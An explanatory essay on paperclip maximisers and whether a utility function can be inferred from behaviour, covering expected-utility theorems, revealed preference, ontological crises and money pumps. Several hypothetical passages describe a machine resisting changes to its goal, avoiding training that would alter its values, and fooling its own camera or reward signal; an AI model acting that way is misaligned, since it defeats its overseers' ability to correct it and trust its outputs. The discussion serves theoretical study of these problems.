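# Paperclip maximisers and whether a utility function can be read off behaviour

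## Goals, utility functions and behaviour

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example well known, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to discuss what a capable system might do with a goal that leaves out everything people care about. They usually describe such a machine as having a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the machine prefers outcomes with higher numbers. It is not obvious that a given machine has such a function, or that someone who sees only the machine's behaviour could work out which function it has. Both questions are older than AI and come from decision theory, the study of how choices relate to beliefs and desires.

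### A machine with two factories

Suppose a machine must decide each morning which of two factories to run. North always makes 500 paperclips a day. South makes 1,000 if its old press holds and none if the press breaks. The outcomes that matter to the choice are therefore 0, 500 or 1,000 paperclips. A preference is a comparison between options, so the machine prefers 1,000 paperclips to 500 if it ranks the larger number higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an optimisation procedure can rank actions without human-like motivation.

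When there is risk, the machine needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the press has a 60 per cent chance of holding and the machine's utility is the number of paperclips. North's expected utility is 500 and South's is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600, so the machine runs South. If 0, 500 and 1,000 paperclips instead have utilities of 0, 8 and 10, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but North's expected utility is 8 and South's is 6, so the machine runs North.

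The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for walking dry without one, the walker should take the umbrella. If they are 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same but the walker should leave the umbrella at home.

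A policy is the full rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet. If the condition of the press varies from day to day, the machine that counts paperclips one for one runs South whenever the chance of the press holding exceeds 50 per cent. The cautious machine, with utilities of 0, 8 and 10, runs South only when the chance exceeds 80 per cent. On a morning when the chance is 90 per cent both run South, and at 40 per cent both run North. An onlooker could see that their policies differ only on a morning when the chance is between 50 and 80 per cent.

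### When preferences fit a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent preferences in this way if and only if they meet four conditions. The preferences are over gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two gambles, or treats them as equally good.
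- Transitivity: an agent that ranks South at least as high as North, and North at least as high as standing idle, ranks South at least as high as standing idle.
- Continuity: if 500 paperclips lie between 0 and 1,000 in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between 0 and 1,000 is exactly as good as a certain 500.
- Independence: the agent disregards whatever two gambles have in common. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether its choice of factory takes effect or both factories stay shut. If it ranked South at least as high as North before, it still does.

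An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying all its values by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices. For example, multiplying the cautious machine's 0, 8 and 10 by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 33 and 41, which represent the same preferences.

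The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching simple gamble doesn't change how good the whole is. Every gamble is therefore as good as a simple gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best in that simple gamble is the original gamble's expected utility.

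The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure utility with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. These numbers compare the traveller's own options and give no way to compare the traveller's enjoyment of Cardiff with anybody else's.

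The four conditions restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another but not what the agent prefers. A machine that cares only about paperclips can therefore satisfy all four, whether or not paperclips are worth having.

People often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over sums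 of money describes both preferences. Whether these people are making a mistake has long been disputed. Some writers expect such violations to become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, but that claim needs arguments beyond the theorem.

AI researchers work more often with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each pair of a situation and an action. The agent maximises the total over time, or its designers train it to do so. For the factory machine, the reward for each day might be the number of paperclips it can expect from that day's run. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on such numbers, is guided by the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the conjecture in full.

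A utility function cannot always be broken up into a sum of simple rewards. Suppose a machine's goal for the month is to have at least one day of 1,000 paperclips, and further such days add nothing. No daily reward that ignores earlier days adds up to that goal. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) proved that an ordinary sum of rewards requires preferences to meet a condition beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The extra condition is unnecessary if each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. But according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which the agent or an outside observer may not have. A simple step-by-step reward may therefore not exist for an observer to find, even when the agent's preferences satisfy the original four conditions.

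### From preferences to actions

The theorem starts from preferences, and a complete set of them at that, covering gambles that nobody will ever offer. An observer starts from actions. Suppose the observer sees the machine run North one morning. At least three different machines would have done so:

| What the machine values | Its estimate of the chance that South's press holds | Expected utility of North | Expected utility of South |
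|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 40% | 500 | 400 |
| Paperclips, cautiously (0, 8 and 10) | 60% | 8 | 6 |
| As few paperclips as possible | 60% | −500 | −600 |

The machine in the last row would rather make no paperclips. It runs North because South would probably make more. A fourth machine might have no interest in paperclips and choose North for its lower electricity bill.

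A utility function is hard to read off behaviour partly because actions reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that preferences meeting certain conditions fix both a single set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including options no one could ever take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection, giving the example of an act that guarantees bliss for everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. Any real record of a machine's behaviour therefore falls far short of the data the theorem needs.

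Under the economists' method of revealed preference, an agent prefers one thing to another if it chooses that thing when the other was available. Most philosophers object that a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, so it cannot be the choice itself. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists, partly because their reading applies to any consistent chooser, including pigeons and rats, whatever goes on in its head. Yet she concedes that the observer must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. If the machine runs North because a faulty gauge shows South's press as broken, it is wrong to describe it as choosing 500 paperclips over 1,000. So even the interpretation that relies most on behaviour requires an account of the agent's beliefs, which behaviour alone may not provide.

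### Three questions to keep apart

The question whether a machine "has a well-defined utility function" runs together several issues that can have different answers for the same machine.

One question is whether any utility function fits the system's preferences. For people with Allais's preferences about money, none does. But the answer depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the kitchen, which looks inconsistent until the description of the second morning includes an important meeting and a wish for steady nerves. If descriptions can be as fine as we like, every system maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the exact course of events the system brings about and 0 to every other. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, raises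 this problem, and its participants have trouble saying which functions should count as reasonable. Finding that a utility function exists is informative only when somebody has fixed beforehand what the outcomes are.

Another question is whether only one utility function fits the behaviour, apart from changes of scale and zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that only one does, given complete preferences over gambles with known probabilities. Savage's theorem shows the same for beliefs and utilities together, given preferences over his enormous range of options. A later theory by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey needs a smaller range of options, but it leaves many pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit the same preferences. These pairs can even differ on which of two events is more likely.

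A utility function or reward function is identifiable from a certain kind of data if enough of that data would single it out, up to differences that never matter. A utility function can be unique without being identifiable in this sense. The cautious factory machine and the one that counts paperclips one for one each have a single utility function, and the two functions differ. Yet an observer who watched one of them for a year of mornings on which the press had a 90 per cent chance of holding could not tell which machine it was. More mornings of the same kind would not help, so the observer would need to see the machine choose under different conditions.

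### Inside the system and outside it

People use "has a utility function" in two senses. They may mean that the function is represented inside the system, which uses it to choose actions, or only that an observer can describe the system's choices with such a function.

Two versions of the factory machine show the difference. The first calculates each morning how many paperclips to expect from each factory and runs the better one. The second follows a single instruction, which is to run South if the gauge shows more than 50 per cent and North otherwise. It assigns no number to any quantity of paperclips. While the factories stay the same, both machines make the same choice every morning, and "maximises expected paperclips" describes both equally well. If North's output falls to 300 a day, the first machine starts to run South whenever the gauge shows more than 30 per cent, while the second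 still uses 50. A longer list of instructions could cover that change too and make their behaviour match again.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function that describes an agent's preferences. Concluding that the agent really has that function inside it takes a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. This premise says that an agent that can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities really does have them. Several philosophers reject it because one can also represent the same agent as failing to maximise expected utility, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, and the preferences alone do not favour either account. A contributor to *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that although the theorems require an agent to act as if it first estimated probabilities and then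 picked the best option, its internal design need not contain separate parts for the two jobs.

A utility function that only describes a system's behaviour may be enough to predict what the system will do in familiar conditions. It is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and it doesn't show an engineer what to change inside the system to give it a different goal. Researchers who collect a system's choices often want to learn about its internals too. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, tests whether the stated preferences of language models fit a consistent utility function, as part of a search for values within the models.

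Knowing how a system was trained does not reveal its utility function either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction a system receives in use, and the objective that best describes what it then does. Training a system with reward does not show that it maximises reward afterwards. An engineer who rewarded the factory machine for every paperclip knows exactly what rewards it received, but not whether the result is the machine that calculates or the one that follows the gauge.

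## The paperclip maximiser and what its utility function must specify

### Where the example comes from

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, need not have human motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he describes how well-meaning programmers could create such a machine by making a mistake in its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

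A paperclip maximiser would resist changing its goal because it would judge the change by its present goal and expect fewer paperclips as a result. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with "a definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clear top goal, and he suspects that people may have no top goal at all. The paperclip maximiser has one because he gives it one. The example therefore shows what could follow from a fixed goal, but it is not evidence that capable machines will have one.

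It is uncertain who thought of the example first. In a March 2003 message to the Extropians mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, mentioned a hostile AI devoted to making endless paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference some months later, though he must have written it before then. Over the years, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers who want AI systems to have the goals people intend, has credited the example in its *paperclip maximizer* entry first to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's message.

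The website later renamed the entry. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that many people took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips. The computer scientist Venkat Arun tells it that way in *Let's make paperclips!*, which asks the reader to imagine giving a capable AI that one objective. Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a system that people try to give some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to those people. Specialists call a badly chosen goal an outer alignment failure, and a goal that the system's makers did not choose an inner alignment failure. Bostrom's programmers make their mistake in designing the goal system, which fits the outer reading better, so readers who took the story that way did not misread his paper.

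The difference matters for the utility function because there is an instruction to interpret only if somebody told the machine to make paperclips. In the squiggle version, "paperclip" is just an onlooker's name for whatever small shape happens to score highly.

### What counts as a paperclip

The standard descriptions of the machine disagree about its goal. Bostrom's machine aims to manufacture paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong that Yudkowsky helped to edit, describes an agent that chooses whatever it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips existing. The AI Alignment Forum describes a machine that maximises the number in its collection, and an older version of the entry adds that it might earn money to buy them. Buying a paperclip enlarges the collection but doesn't increase the number in existence unless a factory makes another to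 replace it. A machine that maximises the number in existence may therefore have no use for a shop's stock, while one that maximises its collection would acquire all of it.

The utility function must also specify what counts as a paperclip. Keith Henson, a member of the SL4 mailing list, suggested that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, answered that none of this matters to a mind that only wants paperclips. That excludes report covers, because holding paper together is not part of the goal, but such a mind would still need a rule for whether plastic clips count.

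Size makes a larger difference. Suppose every object of the right shape scores one point. If an ordinary clip weighs a gram, a tonne of steel makes a million clips and scores a million points. A clip a tenth as long, wide and thick needs a thousandth of the steel, so the same tonne scores a billion. Shrinking the clips further keeps raising the score, down to the smallest object that counts, which is why the renamed version has molecular squiggles. If a clip must be able to hold ten sheets of paper, the machine stops shrinking them sooner. If the function adds up the weight of all clips instead of their number, the machine has no reason to shrink them.

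### When to count

Suppose plan A makes 100 clips at once, each lasting 10 seconds, and plan B makes 10 clips at once, each lasting 1,000 seconds. Which plan is better depends on how the utility function treats time.

| What the function adds up | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips ever made | 100 | 10 | A |
| Clips existing after 5 seconds | 100 | 10 | A |
| Clips existing after 500 seconds | 0 | 10 | B |
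| Clips multiplied by the seconds each lasts | 1,000 | 10,000 | B |
| The same, with each second worth 2 per cent less than the one before | about 915 | about 500 | A |

LessWrong's detailed definition is the fourth of these, with the total taken over the lifetime of the universe. Its shorter definition, which refers to the number of clips existing, could fit any of several rows. If the clips are counted after both sets have fallen apart, both plans score zero, and a machine whose utility depended only on the final number would be indifferent between them.

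A machine whose utility is the number of clips ever made could also keep raising its total with a single gram of steel by bending it into a clip, melting it and bending it again, provided that the remade clip counts as a new one. If its utility were the total number of clip-seconds instead, it would leave the finished clip alone.

### Gambles and endless totals

Two machines can agree about all of this and still act differently under risk, like the cautious factory machine and the one that counts clips one for one. Each might be offered a choice between a certain 100 clips and an even chance of 300 or none. If utility is the number of clips, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 300 = 150, compared with 100 for the certain option, so the machine takes the gamble. If utility is the square root of the number, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17.3, or about 8.7, compared with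 10 for the certain option, so the machine declines. For the square-root machine, the gamble is as good as a certain 75 clips.

The square-root machine's choice also depends on whose clips it counts. Suppose a million clips already exist elsewhere and its utility is the square root of the world's total. A guaranteed 100 more clips would raise its utility by about 0.05, and the gamble would raise it by about 0.075 on average, so the machine now accepts the gamble it declined before. The existing clips make no difference to the other machine's choice. LessWrong removes this ambiguity by making utility linear, which means twice as many clip-seconds are worth twice as much.

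A machine whose utility is linear in paperclips would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling all its clips and a 49 per cent chance of losing them, and would then accept the same bet again. Over 20 such bets the expected number of clips rises by about half, while the chance of having any clips left falls to roughly one in 700,000. Some gambles have an infinite expected total even though every prize is finite. Mathematicians have discussed one of these, the St Petersburg gamble, since the eighteenth century. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 clips if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds one clip to the expected total, and there are infinitely many endings, so a linear machine would give up any fixed number of clips to play.

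The total number of paperclips can be infinite even without gambling. If the universe lasts for ever and the steel never runs out, a factory that makes one clip a day and a factory that makes two both produce infinitely many, so a function that only adds up clips gives them the same value. Infinite utility also violates the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires some gamble between endless paperclips and none to be exactly as good as 500 for certain. If endless paperclips had infinite utility, even a one-in-a-billion chance of them would be better than the 500, so no such gamble could exist.

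The utility function can be repaired in several ways, each of which produces a different machine. One is to discount later clips. If each day's clips count for 1 per cent less than the previous day's, the two factories score 100 and 200. But discounting can reverse the choice between short-lived and long-lived clips, as the table above shows. Another is to rank one plan above another if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. This ranks the two factories correctly but cannot rank plans that keep swapping the lead. A third is to cap utility. If *n* clips are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000), no total is worth more than 1, and every gamble has a finite value. Such a machine becomes very cautious once it has many clips. With a million, it would refuse to try to double them if the attempt carried even a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything.

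### The camera and the factory floor

A utility function needs an input. It could assign numbers to what the machine observes, or to states of the world as the machine represents them.

A designer could define the machine's utility as the number of clips that software counts in the picture from a camera above the factory floor. The machine then chooses a plan by predicting what the camera will show. Running the presses for a day would put 1,000 clips in the picture, but taping a photograph of a million clips over the lens would put a million there, so the machine prefers the photograph. Even without a photograph, the machine loses utility whenever it turns the camera away from its clips to look for more steel, because the software counts only the clips in the picture.

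A function of world states avoids this. The machine then needs a world model, which represents what causes what, and the function counts the clips in that model, including those in the warehouse next door. The model predicts that the photograph would raise the camera reading without adding any clips, so the function scores the photograph at zero and the presses at 1,000. The machine can still be wrong about how many clips exist, but it gains nothing by fooling its own camera.

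De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, recognises that using observations has one advantage, which is that the set of possible inputs stays the same however much the machine's beliefs about the world change. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may learn to manipulate whatever produces the signal. The advantage also disappears if somebody replaces the camera, because the set of possible inputs then changes. De Blanc lists new sensors among the problems his own method leaves open.

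World states bring a different difficulty, because somebody has to determine which of them contain paperclips. A programmer who writes the world model by hand can label the clips, but a model that the machine learns from experience may consist of long lists of unlabelled numbers. A programmer can assign utilities directly only to states he or she understands, as de Blanc points out, and a learned model may be incomprehensible. An engineer could train another component to recognise clips within the model, but the training examples would leave out most of the odd objects that a capable machine could make.

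An onlooker may be unable to tell which kind of utility function the machine has. If the camera covers the whole floor and hangs out of the machine's reach, a machine whose utility depends on the camera's picture and one whose utility depends on the clips themselves will both run the presses all day.

### When the machine's physics changes

A world model can also change after the utility function is written. This is called an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

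De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, and its new model may not include them. A paperclip maximiser could have the same problem. If its utility function counts pieces of bent wire and its new model contains only quantum fields, the function has nothing to count. The machine cannot compare plans until something connects the fields to the wire.

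De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. If *U* gives utilities to old states and *φ* turns a new state into probabilities over old states, the utility of a new state is the average of *U* under those probabilities. His method finds *φ* by looking for the closest match between the two models:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
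2. Predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back.
3. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what each model predicts the agent will observe.

A computer search then adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but it then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new second square from the left to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the middle square to the old second or third with about equal probability. The translated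 goal assigns a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

The goal in this test is an easy one because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's translation would then give 1 to the fourth square of the new corridor, about 0.5 to the middle one and 0 to the rest. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same square in the old corridor but describe different squares in the new one. Nothing in the original utility function favours either description, so the translation's answer comes from the matching method. De Blanc notes that an agent with the original goal might conceivably stop one step short of the new right end, on the square that is still fourth from the left.

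He calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states. His searches also reached several solutions depending on where they began, so an agent's goal after a crisis could depend on an arbitrary starting point.

A translation can fit the old model well and still leave open what the agent should prefer. Suppose a machine could distinguish ten positions along a line and valued them from 0 to 9. Better sensors now let it distinguish a hundred, numbered 0 to 99, with ten in each old position. If each new position inherits the value of its old position, the machine is indifferent between positions 30 and 39 but gains one unit of utility by moving from 39 to 40. A function that rises smoothly could have the same average within each group of ten, and the old utilities do not determine which function the machine should use.

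Ontological crises may be less severe in practice than these examples suggest. A scientist who replaces one theory with another usually learns how the two are related, so a machine that discovered quantum physics would probably also learn how quantum physics explains steel wire. Some machines might never replace their basic model and would explain every new observation in the old terms. Their utility functions would still produce numbers, but those numbers might no longer correspond to anything the builders had in mind. In either case, an observer could find a small shift in the goal harder to notice than a complete collapse, because the machine would still be making something like paperclips.

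### Whether only the words are vague

An obvious reply is that only the English phrase is vague, not the machine. Anyone can write an exact version. For example, a paperclip could be a piece of steel wire between 5 and 15 centimetres long, bent into a double loop. Each one could score a point for every second it exists before the year 2100, and the machine could rank gambles by their expected number of points. These rules would give every outcome a number even if the definition of a paperclip were a poor one.

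The reply is right about a machine that calculates with such a function. Its program returns a number for a bent clip or a very small one, whether or not English speakers would agree with that number. The reply is also right about the squiggle maximiser, whose function may be exact even though no phrase in any language describes it. "Maximise paperclips" then names a large family of utility functions, and each machine has one of them.

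But a utility function that is exact on familiar states may not assign a number to every state. When a machine adopts a new world model, a function written for the old one may give no value to the new states, and that gap is in the machine itself. De Blanc suggests that programmers could list many possible models in advance and translate the function to all of them before they switch the machine on. The machine would then have a complete utility function, but the translation rule would be part of its goal. Two machines with the same program for counting wire but different translation rules would behave identically until they adopted a new model of physics.

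If a machine keeps learning what a paperclip is, its utility function may also change. On Monday it may give plastic clips no value, and by Friday, after more examples, it may value them as highly as steel ones. Each day's function is exact, but no single function describes the machine for the whole week. Bostrom's argument about changing goals implies that on Monday the machine would have a reason to avoid the examples that would change its function, if it foresaw their effect.

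The reply also assumes that the machine contains a utility function that could be exact. The factory machine that follows its gauge has no such function, so nothing in it determines whether plastic clips count as paperclips.

Even if the machine contains one exact utility function, its behaviour may not show which one it is. In a factory where every clip lasts 1,000 seconds, the number of clip-seconds is always 1,000 times the number of clips made. The two functions differ only in scale there, so maximising either one leads to the same choices, including choices between gambles. To tell them apart, an observer would have to offer the machine clips with different lifetimes, as in plans A and B. Its choice between those plans would still not show whether it values plastic clips, or what it would do with a photograph and some tape.

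## A shopper whose choices are tested for a utility function

Economists test for a utility function by studying what a shopper buys when prices differ from day to day. Some purchases rule out every reasonable utility function, but purchases that pass the test usually fit many of them.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 each and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

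| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (apples 1, pears 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday (apples 2, pears 1) | 8 | 10 |

The shopper spends 10 each day. On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost 8, leaving 2 for extra fruit. The shopper chose Monday's basket instead, so it must be at least as good as Tuesday's basket with the extra fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's basket is therefore better than Tuesday's alone. But the same reasoning about Tuesday's choice makes Tuesday's basket better than Monday's. A utility function that increases with the amount of fruit would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

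The contradiction disappears if the shopper swaps the purchases, buying 4 apples and 2 pears on Monday, then 2 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday. The shopper has 8 to spend each day and the other basket costs 10 both times, so neither purchase shows how the shopper compares the two baskets.

The first pair of purchases counts against a utility function only under two assumptions. The shopper must prefer more fruit to less, because a shopper who was indifferent to fruit could buy anything. The shopper's tastes must also stay the same. If guests who dislike pears came to dinner on Tuesday, a function that values pears differently on the two days would fit both purchases.

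### Afriat's theorem

Revealed preference goes back at least to the economist Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s, as Cox, Hobson and Obłój note in *Utility theory front to back* (2012). Samuelson's basic rule is that a shopper who buys one basket when a second is affordable should never buy the second when the first is affordable. Checking purchases two at a time can miss an inconsistency, though. Here is a shopper with 2 to spend each day:

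| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Price of a coconut | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Banana |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Coconut |

The shopper's choices on any two of these days are consistent, but all three together are not, because she picks an apple over a cheaper banana, a banana over a cheaper coconut and a coconut over a cheaper apple.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference covers such chains. A basket the shopper bought beats another directly if the shopper could have afforded the other at the time, and indirectly if a chain of direct comparisons connects the two. The axiom requires that if basket A beats basket B either way, A cost at least as much as B on the day the shopper bought B.

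In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases meets this axiom if and only if some increasing utility function ranks every purchase among the best the shopper could afford. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the modern statement, in which the function can always be chosen to be continuous and concave. Concave roughly means that each extra helping adds no more utility than the one before. So no such list can show that a shopper's utility function has some other shape.

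The theorem also turns the test into arithmetic. For each day *t*, one looks for a number *u* for the utility of that day's basket and a positive number *λ* for the value of an extra unit of money. For every pair of days *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* on day *t* − cost of basket *t* on day *t*).

In the original purchases, Tuesday's basket cost 2 less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so its utility must be lower by at least 2*λ*, using Monday's *λ*. But Monday's basket cost 2 less than Tuesday's at Tuesday's prices, so its utility must also be lower than that of Tuesday's basket, and no pair of utilities can meet both conditions. After the swap, each basket costs 2 more than the other at the prices on the day it wasn't bought, and the inequalities hold if both utilities are 8 and both values of *λ* are 1.

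These numbers also define a utility function. Each day gives a basket a value, which is that day's *u* plus *λ* times the basket's cost that day minus *λ* times what the shopper spent. The basket's utility is the lowest of these values. For *x* apples and *y* pears, the swapped purchases give a utility equal to the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*.

Afriat later proposed a measure of how badly a shopper's purchases fail the test. It counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent, and the score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The first shopper scores 0.8, which can be read as wasting up to a fifth of the budget. A perfect score may just mean that the test was easy. If only the budget changes and prices stay the same, every shopper who spends the whole budget passes, because the basket bought with the larger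 budget is never affordable with the smaller one.

### Different functions, same purchases

The swapped purchases also fit a simpler function, *u* = *xy*. With 8 to spend, the shopper gets the highest product from 4 apples and 2 pears at Monday's prices, and from 2 apples and 4 pears at Tuesday's. Afriat's function, *u* = min(*x* + 2*y*, 2*x* + *y*), also reaches its highest affordable value, 8, at these baskets, although on each day some other baskets tie with the one bought.

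The two functions make different predictions if apples cost 1, pears cost 4 and the shopper again has 8 to spend:

| Utility function | 4 apples and 1 pear | 8 apples and no pears | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xy* | 4 | 0 | 4 apples and 1 pear |
| min(*x* + 2*y*, 2*x* + *y*) | 6 | 8 | 8 apples |

The two original purchases do not even show which of the two baskets the shopper prefers. Both functions give each basket a utility of 8, but min(*x* + 2*y*, 2*x* + *y* + 1) also fits the purchases, and it gives 9 to the basket with more pears and 8 to the other. Moving the extra 1 to the first expression reverses the ranking.

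More data of the same kind may not be enough to identify the utility function. Cox and his co-authors consider an observer who knows how much an investor will spend at every moment and every level of wealth. If the investor has no risky asset to buy, infinitely many utility functions fit this spending. Some make the investor more cautious as spending rises, and others less cautious. Once the investor can also buy a risky asset, Cox and his co-authors can deduce important features of the investor's attitude to risk from the choices.

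A finite experiment may fail to identify a utility function even when complete preferences would determine it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that functions which fit larger and larger sets of choices may never approach the true one. Their positive results concern choices among uncertain payments of money, where the observer knows in advance that more money is better. An observer who did not know whether a machine wanted more paperclips or fewer could not start from a similar assumption.

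### The money pump

A shopper who fails the test could lose money as a result. A trader could buy 4 apples and 2 pears at Monday's prices for 8 and sell them to the first shopper on Tuesday for 10. The trader could then buy 2 apples and 4 pears at Tuesday's prices for 8 and sell them for 10 when Monday's prices return, making a total profit of 4 on sales of 20. If the shopper made the swapped purchases instead, the trader would lose 2 on each of these trades.

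Many writers on AI use examples like this to argue that a capable agent must have a utility function, because otherwise it would keep losing things it values. The best-known example is the money pump. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion.

1. The diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple.
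2. A trader offers onion for the pineapple at no charge, and the diner accepts.
3. The trader offers mushroom for the onion, again at no charge, and the diner accepts.

The diner now has the original kind of slice and one penny less, and the trader can start again. In the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's version, which has no trader, somebody who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between them.

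Both are examples of a dominated strategy, meaning that, compared with another strategy the agent could have followed, it leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Yudkowsky extends the idea to beliefs. An agent that thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails would trade an apple for 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because it expects to get 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It is certain to get only 0.8.

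He also builds a money pump for people with Allais's preferences, which violate independence. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether they play, and a switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, decides which option they get if they do. Before the toss, they face the second pair of options, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they face the first pair, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to the certain $1 million. If they lose the toss, they receive nothing and have still spent the first penny.

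Yudkowsky concludes that an agent which avoids all such losses will look as if it maximises expected utility. He adds that these demonstrations are not proofs, and that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. He suggests that a powerful AI might still look consistent to people because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

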